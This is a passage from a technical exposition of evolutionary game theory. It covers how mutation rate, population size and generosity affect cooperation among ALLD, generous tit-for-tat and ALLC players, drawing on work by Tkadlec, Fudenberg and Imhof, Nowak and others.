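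At u = 10⁻⁶, with 100 revisions per generation, a GTFT mutant appears among the defectors about every 30,000 generations. At this rate, each period of defection lasts nearly seven billion generations, and each period of GTFT lasts about three million.

These numbers hold for one-at-a-time updating, which Tkadlec and colleagues use in their proofs. Simultaneous updating is slightly less noisy, which should make it even harder for GTFT to displace defectors.

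### How the result depends on the parameters

At β = 10, a GTFT mutant is about 2,000 times less likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors. Weak selection would improve its chances. GTFT does worse than defection while it is rare and better once it is more common, and under weak selection chance is more likely to carry it through the early stage. Nowak and colleagues proved, for the Moran process, that under weak selection a mutant's fixation probability in a large population exceeds 1/N if its invasion barrier is below one third. GTFT's barrier is 26 per cent. For 100 players, the formula above shows that selection favours the takeover for β up to about 0.7.

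Cost, generosity and population size matter just as much. The following shares come from the same calculation with β = 10.

| Cost c | Generosity q | Players N | GTFT takes over ALLD once in | ALLD | GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 100 | 225,000 | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 100 | 156 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 100 | 12 | 10% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 577,000 | 98% | 2% |
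| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 266 | 72% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 23 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 48,000 | 98% | 2% |

Rare mutation alone therefore does not guarantee defection. A population of 100 consists mostly of GTFT players if cooperating reduces a player's payoff only slightly, or if GTFT forgives only one defection in a hundred. In both cases, a lone GTFT player loses little to the defectors and needs only a few other GTFT players to do better than them. In each pair of rows that differ only in N, however, the larger population consists almost entirely of defectors.

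### Large populations with only ALLD and GTFT

Tkadlec and colleagues proved two results about what happens as N grows in the rare-mutation limit. The first is for ALLD and GTFT alone. The cooperation rate tends to 1 if

q < (1 − c)/(1 + c),

and to 0 if q is above this value. At c = 0.7 the threshold is 0.3/1.7, or 0.18.

To see why, consider what a mutant strategy must overcome. GTFT players start with a disadvantage of qc, which shrinks steadily to zero as their share rises to the invasion barrier y*. Plotted against their share, the disadvantage forms a triangle with area qc·y*/2. For large N, the fixation probability is roughly e to the power of minus βN times this area. In the other direction, defectors in a GTFT population start with a disadvantage of 1 − c − q and must reach a share of 1 − y* before they lead. Putting in the formula for y* gives the two areas:

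GTFT replacing ALLD: (qc)²/[2(1 − c)(1 − q)],
ALLD replacing GTFT: (1 − c − q)²/[2(1 − c)(1 − q)].

Both takeovers become exponentially rare as N grows, but the one with the larger area does so faster. The ratio of their probabilities therefore goes to zero or infinity, and the population ends up spending nearly all its time with one strategy. That strategy is GTFT if qc is less than 1 − c − q, the condition above. This is also the condition that y* is below one half, so the population spends most of its time with the strategy that has to spread less far to reach y*.

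In the running example, the areas are 0.009 and 0.074. Multiplying them by βN = 1,000 gives exponents of 9 and 74, close to the exact peaks of 9.6 and 71.6. If these were the only two strategies, a population of 100 would be all defectors only about 1/10²⁷ of the time.

This requirement on q is stricter than the one for a Nash equilibrium, which at c = 0.7 allows any q up to 0.3. If q is between 0.18 and 0.3, a large population of the two strategies is nearly always all defectors, because defectors replace GTFT more easily than GTFT replaces them.

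### How ALLC leads back to defection

Tkadlec and colleagues show in their second result that, once ALLC is added, the cooperation rate tends to 0 for every cost c and every generosity q between 0 and 1.

If ALLC mutants can arise, defectors can replace a GTFT population indirectly, through ALLC. An ALLC mutant takes over a GTFT population with probability 1/N, because the two strategies earn the same, and a defector then takes over the ALLC population almost at once. A GTFT population therefore lasts for about N ALLC mutants, while a population of defectors lasts for a number of GTFT mutants that grows exponentially with N. However small q is, the second number exceeds the first by any given factor once N is large enough. At q = 0.01, ALLD's share rises from 10 per cent with 100 players to 98 per cent with 10,000 (see the table above).

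If q is at or above its ceiling of 1 − c, defectors don't need this route, because they do at least as well as GTFT in any mix of the two.

The proof uses an exact formula for the shares of three strategies. Each share is proportional to a sum of three products, and each product describes a way for the other two corners to lead to that one. ALLD's sum includes

(ALLC replaces GTFT) × (ALLD replaces ALLC),

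which in the running example is 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.01. Every other product for the three strategies contains at least one exponentially small factor. The largest of them is 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, and it belongs to GTFT.

In *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) had developed this kind of argument for any number of strategies. They give each takeover a decay rate, the rate at which its probability shrinks exponentially with N. This rate is zero for takeovers that are neutral or favoured by selection. For each corner, they find the set of takeovers that leads there from all the others with the smallest total decay rate. If one corner has a smaller total than every other, a large population spends nearly all its time there. Here the total for ALLD is zero, since GTFT leads to ALLC and ALLC leads to ALLD. The totals for the other two corners are positive, because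 reaching either one requires leaving ALLD, and every takeover of ALLD has a positive decay rate. Fudenberg and Imhof used the method to prove a similar result for a game with a finite expected number of rounds and plain TFT in place of GTFT.

To test whether ALLC was responsible for the loss of cooperation, Tkadlec and colleagues replaced it with a second copy of ALLD, keeping the running example's values. Cooperation returned, and its rate tended to 1 as mutation became rarer.

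In the control, two thirds of mutants are defectors, which doubles the supply of ALLD relative to GTFT. This only doubles the ratio of ALLD's share to GTFT's, which is about 10⁻²⁷ with the two strategies alone. GTFT can survive any number of defectors that arrive one at a time, but adding unconditional cooperators destroys cooperation.

### Why the deterministic equation gives a different answer

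Under the replicator-mutator equation, a population that starts near the cooperative stable point stays there at any small mutation rate. In the rare-mutation limit, however, a large population spends nearly all its time at ALLD. Both results are correct, but they take two limits in opposite orders. In the equation, the population size N goes to infinity before the mutation rate shrinks, whereas in the theorem the mutation rate goes to zero first.

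The order matters because mutation and chance compete along the neutral edge. Mutation, through the few defectors it supplies, holds the mix near 12 per cent ALLC, and random copying moves it away. The rough calculation used earlier for u = 0.01 gives the ALLC share a standard deviation of about

0.1/√(Nu),

which depends only on Nu, the number of mutations per generation.

With a million players and u = 10⁻⁴, there are 100 mutations per generation and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, so the tolerance threshold of 22 per cent is ten standard deviations away. With 100 players and u = 10⁻⁶, there is one mutation every 10,000 generations on average, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 1,000 percentage points. That is impossible for a share and means mutation no longer holds the mix in place. A new ALLC mutant disappears or takes over before any defector arrives to give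 GTFT an advantage.

Fudenberg and Imhof warn that their results depend on the order of the two limits. Taking N to infinity first removes drift, whereas taking u to zero first removes the mutation that opposes drift. Their example is the hawk-dove game, in which each strategy does better when the other is common, so the population need not end up at the corners if N goes to infinity first.

By a rough argument, the time a finite population takes to leave the cooperative stable point grows exponentially with Nu, and the time it takes to leave the defecting one grows exponentially with N. If u is small, leaving defection takes far longer, so even a very large population with a fixed small u spends most of its time defecting in the long run. But both times may exceed any period of interest, and during that period the deterministic equation is the better guide.

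### How rare mutation must be

The theorem concerns a limit, and a modeller needs to know which mutation rates are close enough to it. An older rule of thumb requires the mutation rate to be far below 1/N², or one in 10,000 for 100 players. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, proved that a weaker condition is enough for most games between two strategies. If the mutation rate is small compared with

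1/(N ln N),

the stationary distribution differs little from that of the chain on the corners. Their measure of error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions over all states. For 100 players, 1/(N ln N) is 0.0022.

Both conditions come from the slowest contest in this game, between GTFT and ALLC. The two strategies earn equal payoffs, so a successful ALLC mutant needs about 2N² revisions on average to take over, or 20,000 for 100 players. But in a population of that size, 99 mutants in 100 fail, most of them quickly, so the average contest lasts only about 1,000 revisions. That average grows as N ln N. Under the weaker condition, the population is therefore uniform most of the time, although further mutants may still interrupt one of the rare takeovers.

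The condition gives only an order of magnitude. By the formulas of Wu and colleagues, the fraction of time that a population of 100 with two neutral strategies is mixed is about 1,000 times the mutation rate. To keep that fraction below 1 per cent, the rate must be below 10⁻⁵, far less than 0.0022. In their model, mutants always switch to the other strategy, whereas uniform mutation among three strategies turns GTFT into ALLC only a third of the time, so the limit on u is about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

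The exception to their result is a game in which each strategy does better against the other than the other does against itself. Selection then maintains a mixture of the two, and a contest between them can last exponentially long. The approximation is good only if the mutation rate is below a value of order e^(−N)/√N, where N is the number of players. For 100 players, this is about 10⁻⁴⁵. No two of ALLD, GTFT and ALLC form such a game.

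Wu and colleagues proved their bounds only for two strategies. They speculate that the weaker condition is also enough for more strategies, as long as selection has no stable mixture anywhere in the simplex, including its sides. The game of ALLD, GTFT and ALLC has no such mixture.

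## How the population shifts as the mutation rate falls

With the running example's values, a population of 100 consists entirely of ALLD players 99.95 per cent of the time when mutation is vanishingly rare. At u = 0.025, when two or three players per generation pick a strategy at random, the same population consists mostly of GTFT players. Tkadlec and colleagues found this by simulating the population at eight mutation rates and recording how often each composition occurred.

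### From the centre of the triangle to the ALLD corner

The eight rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is about two fifths of the one before.

| Mutation rate u | Mutations per generation | Where the simulated population usually is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | At the centre, with a cooperation rate of 0.57 |
| 0.40 | 40 | Nearer to ALLD, with more GTFT than ALLC |
| 0.16 | 16 | Near ALLD or near GTFT |
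| 0.063 | 6 | Near GTFT, with a cooperation rate of about 0.9 |
| 0.025 | 2.5 | Near GTFT, with a cooperation rate of about 0.9 |
| 0.010 | 1 | Close to a corner |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | At ALLD, virtually all the time |
| 0.0016 | 0.16 | At ALLD, virtually all the time |

At u = 1 there is no selection. Once players start to copy one another, ALLD spreads because it earns the most at the centre of the triangle. It mainly replaces ALLC, so most non-defectors use GTFT.

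At u = 0.16 the heat map has two peaks, one near ALLD and one near GTFT. All three strategies are usually present, but selection is now strong enough to keep the less successful ones rare. The deterministic equation with tanh also has two stable points at this rate.

The equation still has both points at lower rates, but in the simulations the peak near ALLD almost vanishes at u = 0.063 and u = 0.025. The cooperation rate at the equation's cooperative point is about 0.93 for u = 0.05, so a simulated average of about 0.9 means the population spends little time near ALLD. By u = 0.004, the peak near GTFT has vanished instead. The equation cannot explain this reversal, because the reversal depends on how easily chance moves the population from each point to the other.

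### The valley and the hump

Tkadlec and colleagues plotted the cooperation rate against the mutation rate, u, and found a low stretch at high mutation rates, which they call the valley, and a high stretch at moderate rates, which they call the hump. They first saw both when they included the full range of reactive strategies. As u falls from 1, cooperation declines from 0.5 towards zero, jumps to nearly 1 around u = 0.1, and falls towards zero again around u = 0.0001. The exact positions depend on the cost of cooperation and the population size.

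The starting value of 0.5 is exact for every cost. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns the strategy (p, q) into (1 − q, 1 − p) and leaves the square as a whole unchanged. Tkadlec and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that players who choose strategies at random from the square cooperate exactly half the time. The set of ALLD, GTFT and ALLC lacks this symmetry, and its curve starts at 0.57 for q = 0.1. The curve otherwise has the same shape, whether mutants choose the three strategies equally often or choose ALLD half the time.

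The cooperation rate in the valley can be much lower than the combined share of GTFT and ALLC players. At u = 0.2, the defectors' stable point of the deterministic equation has 70 per cent ALLD, 23 per cent GTFT and 7 per cent ALLC. The cooperation rate there is only about 0.16, because GTFT players mostly meet defectors and retaliate against them.

### How mutation helps a population leave defection

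Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons for the hump. One is that mutation keeps adding GTFT players to a population of defectors, which makes GTFT more likely to reach the number of players at which it earns more than ALLD. That number is 28 in a population of 100 with no ALLC players.

When mutation is rare, a single GTFT mutant must found the whole group, and only one in 225,000 succeeds. More frequent mutation produces more attempts and also lets separate mutants help one another. At u = 0.063, a population near the ALLD corner has six or seven GTFT players on average. They earn a little more when they meet each other, and new mutants replace any that are lost by chance during copying.

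A rough calculation can separate the two effects. It assumes that players update one at a time and that ALLC remains a small, constant share of the population. The table gives the average number of generations that 100 players take to leave defection. For comparison, the last column assumes that each mutant must succeed alone.

| Mutation rate u | Generations in defection | Generations if each mutant acted alone |
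|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 900,000 | 1,700,000 |
| 0.025 | 17,000 | 270,000 |
| 0.063 | 2,000 | 110,000 |

From the first row to the last, the mutation rate rises 16-fold, while the time spent in defection falls more than 400-fold. The simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues use simultaneous updating, which is less noisy, so their times should be longer but should fall in a similar way.

### How mutation protects GTFT from drift

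The other reason concerns populations that already cooperate. Without defectors, selection doesn't stop ALLC from replacing GTFT by random drift. Mutation keeps a small minority of defectors in the population, so GTFT earns more than ALLC and selection opposes the drift.

When an ALLC mutant takes over a GTFT population of 100, the takeover lasts about 200 generations. At a mutation rate of u = 0.025, about 170 ALLD mutants appear during that time, while at u = 10⁻⁶ the chance of even one is less than 1 per cent. ALLD mutants push the mix back towards GTFT, unless GTFT has already become too rare to stop them.

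The heat map at u = 0.025 suggests that this protection is strong. Without defectors, mutation and drift would raise ALLC past the threshold within a few hundred generations. But the simulated population is near GTFT most of the time, so its periods of cooperation must last longer than its periods of defection, which by the calculation above average at least 17,000 generations. Defectors must therefore make cooperation last dozens of times longer than it otherwise would at this mutation rate.

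Too much mutation has the opposite effect, because it supplies defectors and ALLC players faster than selection can remove them.

Mutation also helps cooperation in some other games, but Tkadlec and colleagues argue that it does so differently. They cite a model by McNamara, Barta and Houston (2004) of a repeated prisoner's dilemma that has a known last round and ends early if anyone defects. Each player's strategy is the number of rounds for which they are willing to cooperate. If everyone chooses the same number, a player does better by defecting one round earlier, so cooperation unravels. Mutation keeps some players in the population who will cooperate for longer, which makes it worthwhile to wait. Full cooperation is unstable in that model and needs mutation to support it, whereas in the model with GTFT it is already an equilibrium, and mutation makes it easier to reach and harder to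 lose.

### Removing ALLC

If both explanations are right, mutation should be less useful when there is no ALLC to drift towards. Tkadlec and colleagues tested a population of 100 with only ALLD and GTFT at a cost of 0.6. As the mutation rate changed, cooperation only rose or only fell, depending on q. For large populations, the threshold at this cost is q = 0.25.

Without ALLC, the valley disappears because defectors have no one easy to exploit. In a population of half ALLD and half GTFT, with q = 0.1 and c = 0.6, defectors earn 0.05 and GTFT players earn 0.17. Selection therefore favours GTFT as soon as it begins to matter. With ALLC included, selection at the centre of the triangle favours ALLD.

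The hump disappears because GTFT no longer needs protection. At q = 0.1, the population cooperates more as mutation becomes rarer. Periods of defection become longer because fewer GTFT mutants are available to end them, but periods of cooperation become longer still because a rare defector has almost no chance of taking over from GTFT. A shortage of GTFT mutants therefore cannot by itself explain why cooperation collapses at low mutation rates in the three-strategy model; the collapse also requires the drift to ALLC. The control in which a second copy of ALLD replaced ALLC supports this conclusion.

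### The survival of the weakest

A result about rock-paper-scissors suggests another explanation. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues found in *The Law of the Weakest* that when three species compete in a cycle, the weakest survives and the other two die out. This happens because an advantage for one species can benefit the species that preys on it. If rock becomes better at beating scissors, scissors becomes rarer, so paper, which beats rock, spreads.

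In the reciprocity model, the three strategies would form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which ALLD beats ALLC, ALLC beats GTFT and GTFT beats ALLD. Mutation may benefit GTFT in the end, although it appears to help defectors by supplying them with ALLC players to exploit. As defectors remove ALLC, they also remove the strategy that undermines GTFT.

Tkadlec and colleagues accept that this effect could explain their findings but doubt that it is the full explanation. They reply that mutation not only changes payoffs but also gives players more role models to copy, and that the three strategies do not form a true rock-paper-scissors cycle.

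The reply is stronger for escape from defection than for protection against drift. A lone GTFT player does worse than the defectors around it, so the population needs either luck or a supply of further GTFT players to escape. Rock-paper-scissors has no such barrier, because even a single paper player does well among rocks. Protection against drift, however, works much like the survival of the weakest, since defectors hold down ALLC and this benefits GTFT, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart on that point.

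### Variation that nobody can copy

Tkadlec and colleagues also ran a test that nearly separates mutation's effect on payoffs from its effect on which strategies are available to copy. In each interaction, a player usually used their own strategy but, with a fixed probability, used a random reactive strategy instead. Anyone who copied the player adopted the player's own strategy, not the random one. Biologists call such variation phenotypic, or non-heritable.

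Non-heritable variation protects GTFT from drift, because even a population without ALLD players then contains some defection. Under the paper's payoff formula, at c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the average payoff against a random reactive strategy is 0.12 for GTFT, −0.2 for ALLC and 0.5 for ALLD. The variation does not help a population leave defection, because it provides no GTFT players to copy and increases the defectors' lead.

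With the three strategies and a cost of 0.6, replacing mutation with non-heritable variation still produced high cooperation rates. At a cost of 0.7, as in the running example, non-heritable variation never raised the cooperation rate above 0.5. Changes in payoffs are therefore enough to produce high cooperation at the lower cost, but not in the running example.

The results may differ between the two costs because defection is harder to escape at c = 0.7. With q = 0.1 and rare mutation, about one GTFT mutant in 3,000 takes over a population of 100 defectors at c = 0.6, compared with one in 225,000 at c = 0.7. At the lower cost, the population escapes fairly easily on its own and mostly needs protection against drift afterwards. At the higher cost, it also needs a supply of GTFT players because it rarely escapes without one.

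In the full square of reactive strategies, cooperation again had a valley and a hump as the amount of non-heritable variation changed, but the hump was lower than with ordinary mutation, especially at c = 0.7.

### Larger sets of strategies

The three-strategy model is meant to explain what happens when players can choose from many more strategies, so it matters whether the same pattern appears there. When players could use any reactive strategy, Tkadlec and colleagues found little cooperation at costs above 0.5 if mutation was very rare, but substantial cooperation at u = 0.01, especially in populations of at least 50. With 100 players, cooperation was highest at mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the cost.

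A heat map of the square shows which strategies the players use. At a cost of 0.5 and u = 0.0001, most are close to the edge on which players never forgive a defection. At u = 0.01, most are GTFT strategies of varying generosity.

Memory-1 strategies also depend on the player's own last move. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They include all reactive strategies as well as win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the last move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. The valley and the hump also appeared with memory-1 strategies, at costs of 0.7 and 0.8. The best mutation rates were somewhat higher, between 0.03 and 0.05.

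A memory-2 strategy sets a probability of cooperating after each of the 16 possible outcomes of the last two rounds. Tkadlec and colleagues considered the space of these strategies too large to explore fully, so they allowed only probabilities of 0 and 1, which leaves 65,536 strategies. They added an error rate of 0.001 and averaged 35 runs of 100 million generations for each combination of cost and mutation rate. At low costs, players cooperated even when mutation was rare. At very high costs, they hardly cooperated at low or moderate mutation rates. At intermediate costs, cooperation was high only at moderate mutation rates.

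Mutation helps cooperation where cooperation is possible but hard to establish or keep, not in general. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports a population of 100 in which cooperation was already high without mutation, at 0.825, and fell to 0.756 at a mutation rate of 0.3, a decline not much larger than the statistical error. Some earlier studies varied the mutation rate without noticing any benefit, and Tkadlec and colleagues suggest this is because many of them used payoffs that favoured cooperation anyway.

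### Larger populations

Tkadlec and colleagues calculated every player's payoff against every other player, which takes so long that they simulated at most 200 players. In August 2026, Nowak instead let each player choose one random partner per generation. Players can also be chosen by others, so each plays two games on average. The payoffs are much noisier, but computing time grows only in proportion to the population size, so he could simulate up to 100,000 players. Increasing the number of chosen partners from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

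Nowak's players use memory-1 or memory-2 strategies. Each of a mutant's cooperation probabilities is 0.0001 with probability 1/3, 0.9999 with probability 1/3, and otherwise a random value in between. This favours strategies near the boundary of the strategy space, where the most relevant ones lie. When Nowak drew mutants uniformly, as Tkadlec and colleagues had done, the process became much less efficient.

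For the donation game, he studied memory-1 strategies with a cost of 0.95 times the benefit, so a player pays $14.25 to give the partner $15. He counted the population as cooperative from the time its cooperation rate rose above 0.9 until it fell below 0.7, and as defecting from the time the rate fell below 0.1 until it rose above 0.3. The gaps between the thresholds for entering and leaving each state keep small fluctuations from counting as changes of state.

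With 1,000 players and β = 100, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating when u was below 0.0001. It was cooperative more than 90 per cent of the time for u from 0.0003 to 0.04, and nearly all the time between 0.005 and 0.05. Above 0.05, mutation overwhelmed selection and the population stayed between cooperation and defection. In a population of 100 at the same β, the share of time spent cooperating had a much lower and narrower peak, near u = 0.014.

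Stronger selection did not always increase cooperation. At β = 10,000, players almost never copy anyone who earns less, so a population of defectors rarely crosses the barrier to cooperation. A population of 100 was cooperative at most about 15 per cent of the time. Larger populations still reached almost full cooperation, but only within a narrow range of high mutation rates.

### Costs close to the benefit

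Nowak then raised the cost further, using populations of 1,000 and 10,000. Cooperation stayed high up to a cost of 0.997 but collapsed by 0.998. At 0.997, a player pays $14.955 to give the partner $15, so mutual cooperation leaves each player with 4.5 cents.

Cooperation is hard to maintain at such costs because the reward for cooperating, 1 − c, is close to zero, while a player who defects against a cooperator still saves nearly 1. Increasing β does not change the ratio of these two amounts. A larger population can compensate because random fluctuations affect it less. At a cost of 0.99 and β = 10, with ten mutations per generation on average, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500. Above that, it rose with population size, to about 0.91 for 100,000 players. With β = 100, a population of 1,000 was enough for cooperation at the same cost.

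Population size also explains why Tkadlec and colleagues found so little cooperation with memory-2 strategies at very high costs. At a cost of about 0.95, Nowak found a median cooperation rate of 0.54 for 100 players, 0.97 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 10,000. His memory-2 players could also use stochastic strategies, but he considers his results for 100 players consistent with theirs.

### How long each period of cooperation lasts

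A high cooperation rate can result from long periods of cooperation or short periods of defection. Nowak measured the lengths of both kinds of period at a cost of 0.95 and β = 10, and the results are directly relevant to the two explanations for the hump.

Periods of defection became much shorter as the mutation rate (u) rose, in populations of every size. At very low mutation rates, they lasted about 270,000 generations with 100 players and 80,000 with 1,000. At a rate of about 0.005, they lasted a few hundred generations. This supports the view that mutation helps populations leave defection by supplying reciprocators that can invade.

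Periods of cooperation depended on population size:

- With 100 players, they became steadily shorter as mutation increased.
- With 500 players, they first became shorter and then recovered to about 15,000 generations at u of about 0.0005, slightly less than at the lowest mutation rates.
- With 1,000 players, they reached about 50,000 generations at u of about 0.0003, roughly 2.5 times as long as at the lowest rates.

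At still higher mutation rates, periods of cooperation became shorter in the two larger populations as well.

Nowak argues that populations usually lose cooperation when reciprocators drift towards too much leniency, and that mutation slows this drift in a large population by creating a diverse community. His results for 1,000 players support the claim that mutation protects cooperation. At 100 players, the size that Tkadlec and colleagues used for their triangle, mutation shortened periods of cooperation, but total cooperation rose because periods of defection shortened even more.

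Mutants may still protect GTFT at 100 players, but more mutation also brings more ALLC players, who threaten cooperation. In the three-strategy model with rare mutation, a period of GTFT lasts about 3/u generations, so it is ten times shorter when mutation is ten times more frequent. If mutants also protect GTFT, the periods should shorten less than that, but they may still shorten. At u = 0.025, they could be far shorter than under very rare mutation and still much longer than the 120 generations the formula gives.

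Tkadlec and colleagues' statement that mutation makes the GTFT peak more stable is therefore safest when read as comparing populations with and without defectors at the same mutation rate. It may be false as a comparison between high and low mutation rates. Their heat maps cannot be used to test this, because they show the total time spent at each composition and not the length of each visit.

Nowak's measurements cannot settle this for the three-strategy model either. His players choose from a continuous range of memory-1 strategies, mutants lie mostly near the boundary, payoffs come from a few random games, and the cost is 0.95 instead of 0.7. Any of these differences could change how quickly reciprocators drift towards leniency. But with 100 players, the three-strategy model has few enough possible compositions that a computer can calculate the average length of its cooperative periods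 at each mutation rate without simulation.

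## Plain tit-for-tat in place of generous tit-for-tat

Researchers studied plain tit-for-tat (TFT), which never forgives a defection, alongside ALLD and ALLC long before Tkadlec and colleagues replaced TFT with GTFT. Several found cycles in which a population moves from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC and back to ALLD. With GTFT, the replicator-mutator equation has no cycles in the running example. The studies that found cycles also reduced players' payoffs for retaliating or let players make mistakes, so TFT's lack of forgiveness does not by itself explain the difference.

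### What TFT earns

The table gives average payoffs per round in four versions of the game, with b = 1. TFT starts by cooperating in all four. The last row shows the values that the payoffs approach as mistakes become very rare.

| Version of the game | TFT against ALLD | ALLD against TFT | TFT against TFT | TFT against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless | 0 | 0 | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| m rounds | −c/m | 1/m | 1 − c | 1 − c |
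| Endless, TFT pays v per round | −v | 0 | 1 − c − v | 1 − c − v |
| Endless, with rare mistakes | 0 | 0 | (1 − c)/2 | 1 − c |

In the plain infinitely repeated game, TFT loses nothing to defectors, so its invasion barrier is zero and even a few TFT players earn more than the defectors around them. In a game of m rounds, TFT has the same payoffs as GTFT with q = 1/m, so a ten-round game gives the same payoffs as the running example. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* uses a game that continues after each round with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten when δ = 0.9.

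The last two versions break the tie between TFT and ALLC. When TFT carries a cost, it earns more than ALLC only if defectors make up more than v/c of the population. When players make mistakes, two TFT players keep retaliating against each other, whereas an ALLC player would end the retaliation at once. In both versions, ALLC earns more than TFT when defectors are scarce, so selection moves the population from TFT towards ALLC, a shift that occurs in GTFT populations only by chance or mutation.

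### Finite populations that favour TFT

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied ALLD, TFT and ALLC in finite populations with mutation. In the version of their model that Bladon and colleagues later adopted, two players play ten rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.1. The model subtracts a fixed amount from a TFT player's total, and every strategy is equally likely to mutate into either of the others.

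The population cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. Yet Imhof and colleagues found that the population's time average could be concentrated entirely on TFT.

Fudenberg and Imhof proved a similar result in 2008, for TFT without a cost and with win-stay, lose-shift as a fourth strategy. They let the mutation rate go to zero first and assume that all types of mutation are equally likely. In the donation game with c of at least 1/2, for any target share of time at TFT below 100 per cent, there is a minimum population size N₀ such that, for any larger size N₁, a long enough game gives TFT at least that share in every population between N₀ and N₁. The required number of rounds depends on N₁.

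At costs below 1/2, win-stay, lose-shift can also resist defectors, and the population spends about two thirds of its time at TFT and one third at win-stay, lose-shift. TFT, ALLC and win-stay, lose-shift all earn the same against one another, so each replaces another by drift at the same rate. A population that drifts to ALLC soon falls to ALLD and then returns to TFT. The population can therefore move from win-stay, lose-shift to TFT either directly or through ALLC, but it can move back only directly, so it spends about twice as long at TFT.

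The three strategies alone are enough to show the effect. The next table gives the share of time that the population is all TFT when mutation is very rare, at c = 0.7 and β = 10. It applies the fixation probabilities used earlier for GTFT to TFT without a cost.

| Rounds | 100 players | 1,000 players | 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 89% | 91% | 2% |
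| 1,000 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Endless | 92% | 98% | 99% |

In the endless game with 100 players, one TFT mutant in eight takes over a population of defectors, compared with one in 225,000 when the game lasts ten rounds. In the endless game with 10,000 players, one TFT mutant in 73 still takes over, but only one ALLC mutant in 10,000 replaces TFT. The population therefore leaves defection much sooner than it leaves TFT.

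This is consistent with the theorem of Tkadlec and colleagues that GTFT loses to ALLD in large populations. Their theorem keeps q fixed as N grows, which corresponds to keeping the number of rounds fixed. Fudenberg and Imhof also find that ALLD wins in that case. TFT does well only if the game becomes longer as the population grows. At c = 0.7 and β = 10, the probability that a TFT mutant takes over contains a factor of about e^(−8.2N/m²), where m is the number of rounds. With 100 rounds, this factor is about 0.4 for 1,000 players but 0.0003 for 10,000. The number of rounds therefore has to grow roughly as fast as the square root of N.

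In the endless game with 100 players, a retaliation cost of v = 0.01 lowers the share of time at TFT from 92 to 41 per cent. The cost makes it harder for TFT players to displace defectors. More importantly, selection helps ALLC to replace TFT, so an ALLC mutant succeeds about once in ten attempts instead of once in a hundred.

### How a cost creates a limit cycle

Imhof and colleagues also found limit cycles in the deterministic equation for some combinations of cost and mutation rate. Toupo and colleagues worked out how these cycles arise. Their game repeats forever, and each round has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with v subtracted from TFT's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma but not a donation game, since 5 + 0 differs from 3 + 1.

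Without mutation, any positive cost leads to a population of defectors, as it does with GTFT. The stable limit cycles that Toupo and colleagues were looking for, which attract populations from a range of starting points, cannot occur because a general theorem rules out limit cycles for three strategies under the replicator equation. A population may still circle a rest point forever, but its orbit then depends on where it started.

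Toupo and colleagues then added mutation in one direction at a time. In their first example, a copy of a TFT player turns into ALLC with probability μ, and no other mutation occurs:

dx/dt = x(f_D − f̄),
dy/dt = y(f_T − f̄) − μ·y·f_T.

ALLC gains what TFT loses through mutation. If v and μ are small, the interior of the triangle contains a rest point, which changes stability when the trace of the Jacobian is zero. The published formula for a trace of zero fills several lines, but the equations give a simpler one if the share of defectors comes first:

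x = √[2v/(1 + v)],
y = (4 − 3x)/(8 − v),
μ = (4y + 2x − 2 − v)/(3 − v − 2x).

At v = 0.04, this gives a rest point of 28 per cent ALLD, 40 per cent TFT and 32 per cent ALLC at μ = 0.044, where a supercritical Hopf bifurcation occurs. Just above this mutation rate, nearby populations settle at the rest point, and just below it they follow a small loop that takes about 15 units of time to complete.

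As μ falls further, the loop grows toward a saddle. A population slows down near a saddle, so a trip around the loop takes longer the closer the loop is to it. The loop breaks when it touches the saddle, which is called a homoclinic bifurcation. At still lower mutation rates, almost every population ends up at ALLD.

| Cost of TFT, v | The mixture gives way to a cycle below μ = | The mixture disappears above μ = |
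|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.140 |
| 0.04 | 0.044 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.113 |
| 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.084 |

The two limits meet at v of about 0.30 and μ of about 0.058, and the cycles end there. Cycles do not occur at mutation rates much above 0.072, whatever the cost. Toupo and colleagues computed the lower limit, where the loop breaks, numerically and found that it approaches zero as the cost does. The ALLD corner remains stable throughout, so a population reaches the cycle only from some starting points.

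In a second example, defectors mutate into ALLC. The pattern is similar, even though these mutations give defectors more players to exploit. At v = 0.04, the same kind of calculation gives a Hopf bifurcation at about μ = 0.111. Toupo and colleagues solved the equations for μ = 0.08 and found a cycle in which TFT and ALLC dominate most of the time, interrupted by short spikes of ALLD.

All six one-way mutations and uniform mutation produce stable cycles for some values of v and μ. Under uniform mutation, the cycle can be the only attractor, because the stable point near ALLD can disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation, as it does with GTFT. Toupo and colleagues conjecture that every pattern of mutation allows cycles at arbitrarily small costs and mutation rates. They checked a few patterns informally but have not proved the conjecture.

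### Cycles that chance keeps going

Bladon, Galla and McKane showed in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* that a finite population can keep cycling around a stable rest point, whereas a deterministic limit cycle requires an unstable one.

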